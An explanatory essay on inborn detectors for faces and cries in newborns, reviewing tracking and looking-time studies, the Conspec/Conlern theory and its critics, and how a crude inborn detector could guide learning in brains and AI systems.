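# Inborn detectors for faces and cries, and how they guide social learning in animals and machines

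## What an inborn detector of other animals could do for a learner

Animals treat members of their own species, called conspecifics, differently from everything else around them. They follow them, court them, fight them and answer their cries. A bird or a mammal learns much of what it knows about its conspecifics from experience. A human baby, for example, has to learn which person is its aunt. But some responses to conspecifics appear so early in life that experience seems unlikely to explain them, so researchers have proposed inborn detectors. An inborn detector, which some authors call a template, is a mechanism that exists before the relevant experience and responds to a simple pattern, such as two dark blobs above a third.

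Such a detector is crude and would respond to a paper plate with the right marks on it as well as to a face. The animal will later learn about other members of its species in far more detail than the detector could encode, so it is not obvious what the detector is for.

### Inherited responses and learned concepts

An inborn detector of other animals could help connect inherited reactions to learned ideas. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised March 2025), Steven Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance whose remark about politics implies that the listener is stupid. The remark stings, and Byrnes argues that the capacity to feel that sting is inherited. But the listener understands the remark through activity in neurons that took on their roles over years of learning about grammar, politics and this acquaintance. That activity must somehow set off the inherited reaction.

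Genes cannot wire those neurons directly to the reaction, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to stand for what. The brain could learn the connection only if it had some signal of when it had got things right, and the source of that signal would then need explaining. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, where the learned concepts are the symbols and grounding them means connecting them to the reactions they ought to produce.

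Alex Turner (2022), in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, reached the same obstacle through machine learning. Programmers who want an AI to value trees cannot write code before training that reads the concept "tree" out of the network, because they do not know where the concept will form. Turner thinks the genome likewise cannot anticipate where the brain will learn concepts such as "death" or "my family". But the retinal ganglion cells, which carry raw sensory signals out of the eye, are in predictable places, so genes could build a detector of cute faces that uses these signals and triggers the release of reward. On this view, genes can directly specify little more than a crude detector.

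If learned concepts settle in roughly the same place in most brains, an inherited circuit could look for them there. Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person. This is a good reason to doubt that such a circuit explains why blind people care about others. It is weaker evidence about sighted people, who might come to care in a different way. Turner's estimate of the probability that the genome reaches such concepts directly began below 4 per cent, rose to about 8 and later fell to 3.

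A commenter on Turner's essay offers a more constructive answer, called proxy matching. On this view, an inherited circuit only has to correlate with the right learned circuit during some early phase, closely enough to single it out from the alternatives, even if it doesn't match the finished concept. The learned circuit can then take over. If that is right, a crude detector does the animal little harm as long as it is mostly correct during that phase. Another commenter suggests that genes attach goals mainly to signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which older control systems already regulate. Turner did not see how this would make love of family any easier to specify.

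Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, use "innate" for abilities that arise without "prior specific postnatal input from the environment", and they say they do not mean absolute genetic determination. An innate ability in this sense may depend on conditions that every normal member of the species meets, but not on the particular things one individual happens to meet. So a baby's response to faces is innate if it develops without the baby having seen a face, even if it could not develop in a baby deprived of all stimulation. Sounds reach a fetus before birth, so this definition could count a response to a sound as innate even if it was learned in the womb. For sounds, it is safer to require no earlier experience of the sound at all.

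Some philosophers would drop the word "innate". In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers reports Griffiths's complaint that the word conflates three separate claims about a trait: that it develops in the same way across many environments, that the whole species has it, and that it is an adaptation. Carruthers keeps the word, uses it to mean "unlearned", and treats early appearance and universality as evidence for innateness rather than part of its meaning. He also warns against equating innate with unalterable, since many innate traits are only starting points that experience can change.

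### Attention, labels and reward

A detector that becomes active whenever two dark blobs sit above a third could help a learner by directing its attention, labelling examples for it, or delivering reward or distress. Each of these jobs needs different wiring, though people often treat them as one.

First, an inborn detector could direct attention by making an animal orient, which means turning its eyes, head or body towards something. This changes what the animal sees next and therefore what it has a chance to learn. If something moves at the edge of your vision, you may turn your head before you know what it was, and then see that the neighbours have a new cat. The turn let you learn about the cat but contained no information about cats. A detector that drives orienting therefore needs a connection to the muscles of the eyes and neck, but not to the part of the brain that learns. Morton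 and Johnson, whose theory pairs an inborn detector (Conspec) with a separate learning system (Conlern), point out that the only link between the two could run through the infant's surroundings. The baby keeps turning to faces, so its general-purpose learning gets faces to work on. This effect is limited because young infants turn their heads slowly and unreliably and, as Anderson, Candy and colleagues (2024) note in *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants*, see the world from wherever a caregiver has put them.

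Labelling requires a supervisory signal, which specifies what a learning system's output should have been. A parent supplies one by saying "dog" each time a dog walks past. An inborn detector could supply one internally, by marking whatever the visual system is processing when the detector responds as a member of the animal's own species. Morton and Johnson also consider a weaker signal, equivalent to "learn now", which would set when learning happens without supplying a category.

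A learner trained on a crude detector's labels can become better than the detector. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) explain why in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, using an example from Ullman and colleagues. Suppose the inborn detector picks out hands by the way they move things. A learner can use those detections to learn what hands look like and where they sit on a body. It can then recognise a hand that is lying still, which the detector would miss. Once the learner has several such ways to recognise the same object, each can correct the others.

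It is less clear whether a baby's brain has the pathways to deliver such labels. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) names some candidates, including projections from the amygdala to every level of the visual object-recognition pathway, and connections between the thalamus and visual cortex that are already orderly in newborns. The paper leaves to future work the question of whether they carry any inborn categories.

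The remaining job is to deliver primary reward, a reward signal fixed in advance by evolution or a designer, rather than a value the learner acquires. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives food and warmth as the obvious cases. Distress works the same way, but as negative reward. For example, Carruthers notes that people find bitter tastes unpleasant without having learned to, though they can come to enjoy them, as coffee drinkers do. A detector with this job would make the sight of a face pleasant, or the sound of a cry unpleasant, and the animal would then learn whatever actions let it see more faces or hear fewer cries.

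A label and a reward give a learner different information. Suppose a network produces the outputs y₁, y₂, …, yₙ when the correct outputs were t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. A supervisory signal such as a label provides the whole list of errors, t₁ − y₁ and so on, which the learner can use to work out in which direction to adjust every connection. A reward is a single number, r, that rates what the learner did without specifying what would have been better, so the learner has to vary its behaviour and see whether r goes up. Marblestone and colleagues conclude that learning from reward is generally much less efficient. The gap narrows when a detector only distinguishes "face" from "no face", because the label is then a single number too. The brain still uses the number differently in each case, treating a label as the correct classification and a reward as a reason to repeat an action.

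Marblestone and colleagues list almost the same uses for an inborn detector. It could bias the input to a learning network towards things that matter to people, train simple classifiers directly, or provide a local reinforcement signal. A local signal trains one network inside the brain to pick out a feature, and it need not make the animal seek anything.

Evidence that a detector does one of these jobs is therefore not evidence that it does another, and each job needs a different test. If a detector only steers the eyes, it should give faces no further advantage in learning when experimenters make an animal look at faces and at some other pattern for equal times. If it also labels what the animal sees, disabling it during the lesson should change what the animal learns, even though its eyes receive the same images. If it rewards the animal, the animal should take up a new behaviour, such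 as pressing a lever, just because doing so makes a face appear.

The jobs also differ in how much they help solve the puzzle about learned concepts. Attention alone does little, because a baby who has gazed at faces for months may have an excellent concept of a face that is still not connected to the inherited reactions. Labelling helps more, because a circuit that learns to predict the detector's signal has an output in a place that genes could specify, where other inherited circuits can use it. Byrnes's proposal, which divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem of inherited circuits and a Learning Subsystem, depends on this step. Reward attaches value immediately, but to the crude pattern, so the result depends on what the learner comes to associate with that pattern.

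### The brain and eyes of a newborn

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and adults depend on it to recognise particular people and objects. The Asterisk essay describes it as a learning machine that starts out somewhat like an untrained artificial neural network. Carruthers puts more weight on inherited structure and counts the visual system as an innate mechanism specialised for learning about one domain. Neither view requires anyone to be born with knowledge of a particular face.

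The superior colliculus evolved much earlier. *Seeing without a Scene* describes the colliculi as two bumps on the roof of the midbrain, each with direct input from the opposite eye. They use visual input to direct movements of the eyes and head. The counterpart in birds, fish and frogs is the optic tectum, which can guide behaviour with little recognition. A frog turns towards a small moving object, which is probably food, and away from a large one, which may be a predator. The Asterisk essay credits the mammalian colliculus with quick, built-in detection of faces. That claim is hard to establish because the colliculus also receives input from visual areas of the cortex, as *Brain-wide arousal signals are segregated from movement planning in the superior colliculus* describes, so its neurons might respond to faces only because the cortex has already detected them.

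Newborns see little except coarse, high-contrast shapes. Vision scientists measure fineness of detail in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit into one degree of the visual field. Morton and Johnson put the newborn's upper limit at about two cycles per degree, with the best sensitivity between 0.2 and 0.5. At a distance of 30 centimetres, a newborn therefore cannot see stripes finer than about two and a half millimetres per pair, and most easily sees pairs between one and two and a half centimetres wide. On a face at that distance, the eyelashes are invisible, but the eyes and mouth appear as dark patches. Even a one-month-old at normal viewing distance can make out only the hairline and vague darker areas around the eyes and mouth.

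*Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that infants' contrast sensitivity is also 50 times lower than adults', even at three months. According to a University of Oslo account of research that simulated newborn vision, facial expressions are distinguishable up to about 30 centimetres away. Magnussen, one of the researchers, adds that this leaves open whether a newborn can make sense of what it sees.

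A detector for three blobs needs roughly as much detail as a newborn's eyes can provide. This also makes it hard to prove that the detector exists, since a baby might turn to a face simply because its large, dark, well-spaced features are easy to see.

### Measuring what a baby prefers

Babies cannot report what they see, so researchers measure where they look. In a tracking test, the experimenter holds a pattern in front of the baby's face, waits until the baby looks at it, and moves it slowly to one side. The score is the angle the baby's eyes or head turn to follow the pattern before the baby stops. In a looking-time test, the pattern stays still. The experimenter may show one pattern at a time and record how long the baby looks before turning away, or show two side by side and compare how long the baby looks at each.

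These methods measure slightly different things. Newborns cannot follow a moving object smoothly. They hold their gaze still until the object has drifted about 10 degrees to the side, then jump to catch up with it, which is why Morton and Johnson describe tracking at this age as repeated orienting. A tracking test therefore depends on peripheral vision, as does a test with two patterns set far apart, but a test with a single pattern straight ahead does not. The same baby can therefore show a preference on one test and none on another without either result being wrong.

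In this literature, "preference" means looking longer at something or following it farther. Morton and Johnson say that the term should not be taken to imply "willful preference or motivated interest", since longer looking can have other causes. Theorists cited by Anderson and colleagues think that young infants look longest at scenes with a few strong edges because they can see those scenes clearly. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* also refers to earlier studies in which the maximum complexity of the patterns infants favoured increased with age. Familiarity matters too, because a baby who has seen one picture many times will often look longer at a new one.

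When a baby looks longer at one pattern than another, this shows that its visual system registered some difference between them. But a baby who looks equally long at a face and a scrambled face may be unable to tell them apart, or may see the difference and have no reason to look longer at either.

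## Newborn babies who turn to follow a drawn face

The experimental case for an inborn face detector in humans starts with *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975), which tested 40 babies with a median age of 9 minutes. The experimenters moved four patterns past each baby: a drawn face, two scrambled versions of it, and a blank. The babies turned their eyes and heads farther to follow the intact face than to follow any of the others. Goren and colleagues reasoned that the babies had not yet seen a real face, and suggested that people may respond to faces without having to learn to. The delivery staff and experimenters wore masks, but Morton and Johnson describe the masks as partial, so the babies may have glimpsed some of a face.

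Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade. A referee of Morton and Johnson's paper said that most of developmental psychology had rejected the idea behind it for nearly twenty years. One reason was that other laboratories repeatedly found no interest in faces among babies several weeks older, and it is hard to see why a baby would prefer faces at nine minutes old but not at a month.

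### Repeating the test in the first hour of life

Maurer and Young's *Newborn's following of natural and distorted arrangements of facial features* (1983) partly replicated the original result. Newborns' eyes followed a face farther than a severely scrambled face, but no farther than a moderately scrambled one. Their head turns showed no preference. Morton and Johnson think the moderately scrambled drawing still looked enough like a face to trigger the detector, because the eyebrows stayed in place and the mouth stayed in the middle below them. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the result was known.

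In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) then ran the test with 24 healthy babies with a mean age of 37 minutes. The three patterns were flat white head shapes, about 17 by 19 centimetres. One had the black features of a face, one had the same features scrambled, and one was blank. The baby lay on its back on the experimenter's lap, with a large protractor arching around it. The experimenter held each pattern about 20 centimetres from the baby's face and moved it to one side at about 5 degrees per second. If the baby barely turned, the experimenter tried again, up to seven times. She then repeated the procedure on the other side. The baby's score for each pattern was the average of its largest turns to the left and right, with a maximum of 90 degrees.

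The experimenter shuffled the patterns beforehand and saw only their identical, unmarked backs, so she didn't know which one she was holding. If she had known, she could easily have biased the results, for example by moving the face slightly more slowly. Two observers scored the videotapes without knowing the purpose of the study or what was on the patterns, and their scores agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

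On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. Their head turns followed the same order. The scrambled features added 19 degrees of eye movement over the blank, and arranging them as a face added only 8 more. In this experiment, then, most of the extra following came from the presence of features, and a fairly small part came from their arrangement as a face.

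The same team ran another experiment in a different maternity hospital, with 41 babies between 15 and 69 minutes old, to find out which aspects of the face mattered. Besides the drawn face, they used three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, the same three squares upside down, and a face with its features in the wrong places. The babies' eyes followed the face farther than they followed the upside-down squares or the rearranged face. Their eyes also followed the face farther than the upright squares, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .064). This time, head turns did not distinguish between the patterns.

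Morton and Johnson conclude that the simplest hypothesis is a detector for three blobs, since the experiments had not shown a clear difference between responses to the three squares and to the full face. But the babies did not follow the upright squares significantly farther than the upside-down ones either, as they should have if they had a detector for three blobs in the right places. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues more cautiously suggest that both the arrangement and some aspects of the features are important. In a later experiment, one-day-olds turned their eyes slightly more for the three squares than for the face, but again the difference was not significant. The tracking tests therefore support some sensitivity to the structure of faces, but they don't establish exactly what the detector responds to, and researchers still dispute which features of a pattern matter.

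Morton and Johnson cannot entirely rule out that the babies learned about faces very rapidly in the half hour before the test, but their results don't support this. If the babies had learned, older babies should have shown a stronger preference, because they had seen more faces. Instead, the correlation between age and preference was slightly negative among the 41 babies (r = −.20, not significant) and more strongly negative in a separate group of 20 babies on their second day of life (r = −.50). Morton and Johnson also cited reports that newborns imitate facial gestures, but that evidence now looks weaker. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) cites a review in which sticking out the tongue was the only one of 18 gestures that newborns reliably copied, and babies may do that whenever something excites them.

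Not every laboratory has found the preference. In *Newborns discriminate schematic faces from scrambled faces*, Easterbrook and colleagues (1999) tested 35 babies between one and three days old. The babies followed patterns with facial features farther than a blank of the same overall brightness, but they did not follow the face farther than the scrambled face. They could still tell the two apart, so poor eyesight does not explain the lack of preference.

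### No preference at one month

Psychologists had doubted Goren and colleagues because of results from looking-time tests on older babies. One of the more careful examples is *Infants' Perception of Natural and Distorted Arrangements of a Schematic Face* (Maurer and Barrera, 1981), which showed babies three drawings, one at a time: a face, a scrambled face with left-right symmetry, and a scrambled face without it. Two observers watched through holes beside a projection screen and timed how long the drawing's reflection was near the centre of the baby's pupil. One of them never knew which drawing was showing.

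The 20 one-month-olds looked about equally long at the face and both scrambles, and half looked longer at the asymmetrical scramble than at the face. The 15 two-month-olds preferred the face. Twelve looked at it longer than at the asymmetrical scramble, and 11 longer than at the symmetrical one.

Maurer and Barrera then tested whether one-month-olds could see the difference between the drawings but had no preference. They showed new groups of babies the asymmetrical scramble repeatedly until their looks had shortened by more than half, then showed them the other two drawings to see if their interest revived. Of the 18 two-month-olds, 17 looked longer at the face than at the now-familiar scramble. Only 13 of the 24 one-month-olds did, which is about what would be expected by chance. Their explanation is that one-month-olds rarely look inside a figure and instead fix on the hairline or chin,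 so they miss changes to the eyes and mouth.

In a similar experiment, Morton and Johnson showed babies aged 5, 10 and 19 weeks four drawings: a face, three squares, a face with misplaced features, and a scramble. The 5-week-olds had no preference, and the 10-week-olds looked longest at the face. The 19-week-olds looked least at the face, with 12 of the 15 looking at it less than at each of the other drawings.

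A single group of researchers reproduced both sets of findings. Babies prefer a drawn face in the first hour of life, show no preference at one month, and prefer it again at two months. Neither gradual learning nor the steady maturing of a single part of the brain would produce this pattern.

### Three explanations and a rotating chair

Morton and Johnson considered three explanations for the apparent dip in babies' preference for faces between birth and two months. A single mechanism might work at birth, weaken, and recover by two months. Or a single mechanism might never weaken, and the dip might appear only because researchers tested newborns by tracking and older babies by looking time. If tracking is more sensitive, it would detect a preference that looking time misses. Or there might be two mechanisms, an early one that shows up in tracking and then fades, and a later one that shows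 up in looking time.

All three explanations fit the results so far. To tell them apart, researchers had to give the tracking test to older babies, for whom their predictions differ.

| Explanation | Tracking test at one month | Tracking test at two months |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism that dips and recovers | No preference | Preference for the face |
| One mechanism, with tracking as the more sensitive test | Preference for the face | Preference for the face |
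| Two mechanisms | Depends on when the early one fades | No preference |
| What the experiment found | Preference for the face | No preference |

Five-month-olds were too big to lie under the protractor, so the researchers moved the baby instead of the picture. Each baby sat on a trained holder's lap in a motorised chair, about 90 centimetres from a screen. One of the same four drawings appeared, and after five seconds the chair began to turn slowly through 90 degrees. The baby had to keep turning its head and eyes the other way to see the picture. Someone who did not know which picture was showing judged from videotape when the baby stopped looking. The score was the angle the chair had reached at that point. Each baby saw every picture twice, once with the chair turning in each direction.

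The 38 babies aged about 5 weeks kept the face in view for longer than any of the other three drawings, but at 10 and 19 weeks the choice of drawing made no significant difference. Babies of about 5 weeks show no preference in a looking test, so the tracking result at that age rules out a single mechanism that has temporarily weakened. Babies of 10 weeks do show a preference in a looking test but showed none in the chair, which rules out the idea that tracking is simply more sensitive. The remaining explanation is that there are two mechanisms. One could still argue for a single preference that babies express through tracking when young and through looking when older, but Morton and Johnson point out that this amounts to the same thing, since it needs two separate routes from the preference to behaviour.

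The statistical evidence for this is not very strong. The overall test at 5 weeks only just reached significance (p = .043). The degrees of freedom reported for the older groups imply 21 babies in each, so those groups were less likely to reveal a small preference. Morton and Johnson also split the youngest group by age. The 21 babies aged 23 to 30 days followed the face farther than the scramble or the misplaced features, though not farther than the three squares, while the 17 babies aged 34 to 43 days showed no significant preference. They infer that the early mechanism fades between four and six weeks, but a test with 17 babies could easily have missed a real preference. The crossover between the two kinds of test supports the existence of two mechanisms better than the age split supports a date for one of them fading.

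Morton and Johnson doubt that the early mechanism needs a moving picture. They cite an experiment by Kleiner in which newborns looked longer at a still picture of a face than at other still patterns. Her two pictures were about 50 degrees apart from the baby's point of view, so whichever one the baby looked at, the other was far out to the side. An older experiment with pictures only 30 degrees apart had found no such preference. Morton and Johnson provisionally conclude that the early mechanism turns a baby towards a face at the edge of its vision, and that looking tests with a single picture would therefore miss it.

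### Conspec and Conlern

Morton and Johnson call the early mechanism Conspec and the later one Conlern. They define both terms broadly enough to apply to any species, partly because experiments on newly hatched chicks had already suggested a similar division.

Conspec contains structural information about what members of the animal's own species look like, meaning information about how the parts of a pattern are arranged. For a face, this might be no more than the three blobs on something of about the right size, or even two circles side by side. Conspec only has to pick out a parent's face from the ordinary things around a cradle. It does not have to distinguish a human face from a monkey's, because human babies rarely see monkeys. Conspec must also be innate in Morton and Johnson's sense.

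Conspec makes human newborns turn toward faces, but it competes with everything else that attracts their eyes. Morton and Johnson found that newborns responded far more to a checkerboard designed to suit their vision than to a drawn face. This result is consistent with the theory, which claims only that a face attracts newborns more than its visibility alone would predict.

Conlern is whatever system acquires and keeps specific information about what other members of the species look like. It may not be specialised for faces. Morton and Johnson mention a study of people who had judged dogs at shows for at least ten years. The judges had the same unusual difficulty recognising upside-down dogs that adults have with upside-down faces, but only for the breed they judged. Some researchers had taken the difficulty with faces as a sign of a dedicated face system, but some of what looks special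 about faces may come from practice. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski later described Conlern as a system suited to this kind of material, which comes to specialise in faces because faces are what it normally receives.

Conspec could select Conlern's input by steering the baby's eyes, with no connection between the two inside the brain. It could also send Conlern the "learn now" signal, or act as a filter that lets only face-like patterns through. Morton and Johnson also considered a fourth possibility, that Conspec and Conlern are one mechanism and learning gradually refines the inborn template. They rejected this for human babies partly because of the gap at one month, since a steadily improving template should not stop working halfway. They could not choose between the other three from the human evidence, and adopted the arrangement with no internal connection because it required the fewest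 assumptions.

The theory explains the odd timetable by a change in which system guides the baby's gaze. At birth, Conspec, which the theory places mainly in evolutionarily older structures beneath the cortex, strongly influences where the baby looks. Over the first weeks, Conlern, which depends on the cortex, takes in information about faces but does not yet control the eyes. In the second or third month, the cortex takes over and suppresses the older pathway, so the tracking preference disappears. By then Conlern has learned enough to produce its own preference in looking tests. At one month, Conspec's influence is fading and Conlern is not yet ready to produce a preference.

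By five months, babies have learned so much about faces through Conlern that a motionless black-and-white drawing of one bores them. Morton and Johnson tested this by making the features inside the drawing move slightly. Five-month-olds then looked longer at the face than at scrambled drawings whose parts also moved, although motion did not increase their looking overall. This suggests that the babies were still interested in faces but had come to expect them to move.

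Morton and Johnson cite research on hearing that shows a similar pattern. Newborns turned towards a voice or a rattle almost every time, babies of 80 to 100 days did so only 40 per cent of the time, and babies of 120 days nearly always did so again. These older babies turned about twice as fast and seemed to be searching for the source. This too looks like an early reflex that fades before a later system takes over.

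The theory predicts that a newborn should prefer a face when it appears off to one side but not when it appears alone straight ahead. The preference should not depend on how many faces the baby has seen, and it should fade in the second month. Later learning should depend on the faces the baby meets, so a baby raised among unusual faces should start with the ordinary inborn preference and become an expert in the unusual ones. The experiments show that newborns turn towards faces, but they provide no evidence that the detector labels what the baby sees or makes the sight of it rewarding.

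It is also unclear how much of a baby's experience of faces is due to Conspec. *Face Processing in Early Development* (Carnevali, Gui and colleagues, 2022) cites studies with head-mounted cameras in which faces were in view for 21 per cent of a three-month-old's day, and the face was usually the main caregiver's. If most of those faces are in view because the caregiver leaned over the cot, a baby without Conspec might still learn about faces nearly as well.

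Morton and Johnson say that Conlern does not affect where babies look until about two months, but they also discuss an experiment that conflicts with this. Bushnell and colleagues showed babies, who were less than two days old on average, their mother's face beside that of another new mother with similar hair and complexion. The women kept still and silent, and the researchers controlled for smell. The babies spent 60 per cent of their looking time on their mothers. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (Reynolds and Roth, 2018) describes a similar preference in 45-hour-old babies who had spent only about four hours with their mothers. Babies are not born knowing what their mothers look like, so learning must already affect where they look. Morton and Johnson suspect that such young babies recognise their mothers by hairstyle or the outline of the head, and they allow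 that Conlern may have to be several learning systems rather than one. This preserves the distinction between an inborn detector and learning, but it means giving up the claim that learning has no influence on looking for the first two months.

Reynolds and Roth also describe brain measurements, taken with light shone through the scalp, from babies between one and five days old. Part of the cortex responded specifically to moving faces, and responded more strongly in babies who were more hours old. This fits the theory's claim that the cortex starts learning about faces early. It also means that a preference measured only a day or two after birth may be partly learned.

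The theory's proponents have also revised it. In 1991 Morton and Johnson expected the cortex to suppress Conspec within months. By 2014 Johnson and colleagues thought that the inborn route keeps working into adulthood, where it helps people turn quickly towards faces. They also proposed that it detects eye contact, and that besides turning the baby's head it activates parts of the cortex that later specialise in social information. The last proposal matters most for how a crude detector can help a learner, because it would give Conspec a direct influence on the learning system. However, it depends on a disputed pathway through the brain, and newborns' behaviour alone cannot show whether that pathway activates the cortex in this way.

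### A larger sample, with a pendulum for comparison

In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) tested far more newborns than the tracking studies had. They recruited 200 at a Cambridge hospital and got usable data from 130, whose mean age was 33 hours. Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 20 centimetres from a laptop, and watched a silent 70-second video. One side showed a young woman smiling and moving her head. The other showed a swinging Newton's cradle, a desk toy in which hanging metal balls knock against one another. The two images were the same size and moved at about the same average speed. The face was on the left for some babies and on the right for others. Three people timed the babies' looks from recordings without knowing the baby's sex or which side the face was on.

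The babies spent 54.75 per cent of their looking time on the face, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. The effect size, d, was 0.26, meaning the average preference for the face was about a quarter as large as the typical spread between babies. With that much variation, many babies must have looked longer at the pendulum.

The paper prints a t statistic of 33.56 for this result, which cannot be right. The t statistic is the distance between the average and chance, divided by the standard error. With 130 babies and an effect size of 0.26 it should be about 3:

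t = d × √n = 0.26 × √130 ≈ 2.96

Recalculating from the published means and standard deviations gives 2.94. Comparing 54.75 with 0.5 instead of 50 produces the printed figure, so someone probably mixed up percentages and proportions. The preference remains statistically significant after the correction, with a p value of about .004 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 51.6 to 57.9 per cent. A separate analysis of looking time also showed a preference for the face, which the babies looked at for 32 seconds on average, compared with about 25 for the pendulum.

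Khan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether girls and boys differ. Girls spent 58.5 per cent of their looking time on the face and boys 51.2 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p = .023). Taken alone, the boys showed no clear preference, because their figure was so close to 50 per cent. But Khan and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of 20 earlier experiments on newborns that found no overall difference between the sexes, so it is too early to conclude that only girls are born with a face preference.

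The study gives good evidence that newborns look somewhat longer at a moving face than at this particular moving object, but it cannot show that the face's structure was the reason. A woman's face and a pendulum made of a row of metal balls also differ in colour, contrast, outline and how their parts move. Khan and colleagues chose the pendulum because it looked so unlike a face, to avoid setting off a face detector by accident, and they acknowledge that any of these other differences might have attracted the babies. A test of structure needs a comparison picture with the same parts rearranged, like the scrambled and upside-down patterns in the tracking studies. The babies' age is a further limitation because by 33 hours they had seen many real faces, unlike babies tested at nine minutes.

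### A claimed preference before birth

A fetus has never seen a face, so a preference for face-like patterns before birth would be strong evidence that it isn't learned from looking at people. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) reported such a preference in the last third of pregnancy in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*. They shone three red dots of laser light through the mother's abdomen, arranged either with two dots above one, like eyes and a mouth, or upside down. They put the dots at the edge of the fetus's field of view, where fetuses probably see best, and then moved them, as Neuroskeptic explains in *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus?*. Using ultrasound, Reid and colleagues found that fetuses turned their heads more often to follow the face-like arrangement.

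Reid and colleagues have since corrected the paper twice. In 2017 they replaced the means and standard deviations, which were wrong because of an error in a table. They said the effect was still in the same direction and was statistically stronger. In 2018 they added that they had left out two recordings because the scans were corrupted, and they fixed a misprinted equation.

In *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues raised three more serious objections to the study, which had analysed data from 39 fetuses. They found substantial problems with the choices made in the analysis, the interpretation of fetal behaviour, and the treatment of what happens to light as it passes through the mother's body. The last problem may be the hardest to answer. According to The Daily Beast's *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong*, two of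 the critics thought that layers of tissue might have turned the triangles of dots into egg-shaped blobs. If the dots merged before they reached the fetus, its head turns cannot have been a response to two eyes and a mouth.

Reid and colleagues replied that these objections do not undermine their conclusions, and that the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the study. Marco Del Giudice, whose estimates of the light inside the womb they had used, told The Daily Beast that both sides were relying on "very limited data and a certain amount of guesswork". Reynolds and Roth also call the study highly exploratory and want it replicated before anyone draws strong conclusions. Until then, the tests on babies in their first hour are much better evidence that babies do not have to learn the preference from seeing faces.

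## Which features of a pattern attract newborns

Newborns follow a drawn face farther than most scrambled ones, but the two differ in several ways. The drawn face has three dark patches in particular places, more dark patches in its upper half than its lower, and a pair of dark spots side by side. Psychologists have credited each of these features with attracting newborns. Others argue that babies look at whatever they can see best, that they inherit a much more detailed idea of a face than three blobs, or that they learn what faces look like within hours of birth. Most of these accounts predict that a baby will prefer an upright face to an upside-down one, so the most useful experiments use patterns for which the accounts make different predictions.

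### A detector on a nine-cell grid

An invented example shows how two of the accounts can disagree. In a three-by-three picture, each cell is either dark (1) or light (0). A three-blob template adds 1 for a dark cell at the top left, top right or bottom centre, where the eyes and mouth belong, and subtracts 0.5 for a dark cell anywhere else. A top-heavy rule only subtracts the number of dark cells in the bottom row from the number in the top row.

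| Pattern | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Template | Top minus bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Inverted face | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Three across the top | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Contrast-reversed face | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | −3 | −1 |
| American power socket | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 3 | 1 |

The template and the top-heavy rule both predict that a baby will prefer the face to the inverted face, so that comparison cannot distinguish them. But if the baby sees the face beside the row of three, the template predicts a preference for the face, and the top-heavy rule predicts a preference for the row.

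The socket, with two slots above a round hole, has the same cells as the face, so it is a false positive for either rule. A British socket, with one slot above two, would score the same as the inverted face.

### Looking at whatever is easiest to see

The sensory hypothesis does without any knowledge of faces. It holds that babies look at whatever their eyes register most strongly, and that faces happen to have large, high-contrast features. The mathematical version, called the linear systems model, uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a picture down into a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. The amplitude spectrum gives the strength of each set of stripes. The phase spectrum gives the positions of the dark and light bands, and so carries most of the information about how the picture is arranged. In outline, the model weights each amplitude by how well a newborn can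 see stripes of that width, then adds up the remaining energy:

E = Σ [S(f) × A(f)]²

A(f) is the strength of the stripes at f cycles per degree, and S(f) is the newborn's sensitivity to them. The baby should look longer at whichever picture has the larger E. Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) acknowledge in *On the Reasons for Newborns’ Responses to Faces* that this works very well for checkerboards, stripes and bull's-eyes. But the formula leaves out phase. Rotating a picture by 180 degrees changes its phases but not its amplitudes, so the formula predicts that babies will look at a picture equally long whether it is upright or upside down.

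Kleiner tested the model in 1987 on babies with an average age of 1.7 days. She made two hybrid pictures by swapping the amplitude spectra of a drawn face and a lattice. The first had the face's amplitudes and the lattice's phases, and looks nothing like a face to an adult. The second had the lattice's amplitudes and the face's phases, and looks somewhat like a face partly hidden by a lattice. When shown both hybrids, the babies preferred the first, as the model predicts, and spent 63 per cent of their looking time on it. But when Kleiner paired the first hybrid with the original face, they spent 69 per cent of the time on the face. The model predicts 50 per cent, because those two pictures have the same amplitudes.

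Kleiner then proposed that babies compare visibility first, and arrangement only if visibility is equal. That did not explain why they showed no preference between the lattice and the hybrid with the face's phases, so she added a stage between the two. Morton and colleagues object that three stages are a lot to fit to six comparisons. Morton and Johnson suggest instead that a three-blob template works alongside a system that responds to visibility. The template would respond to the original face but not to either hybrid, so visibility would decide between the hybrids. Their colleague Maurer did not join them in suggesting this, because studies in which newborns had shown no preference for a face troubled her.

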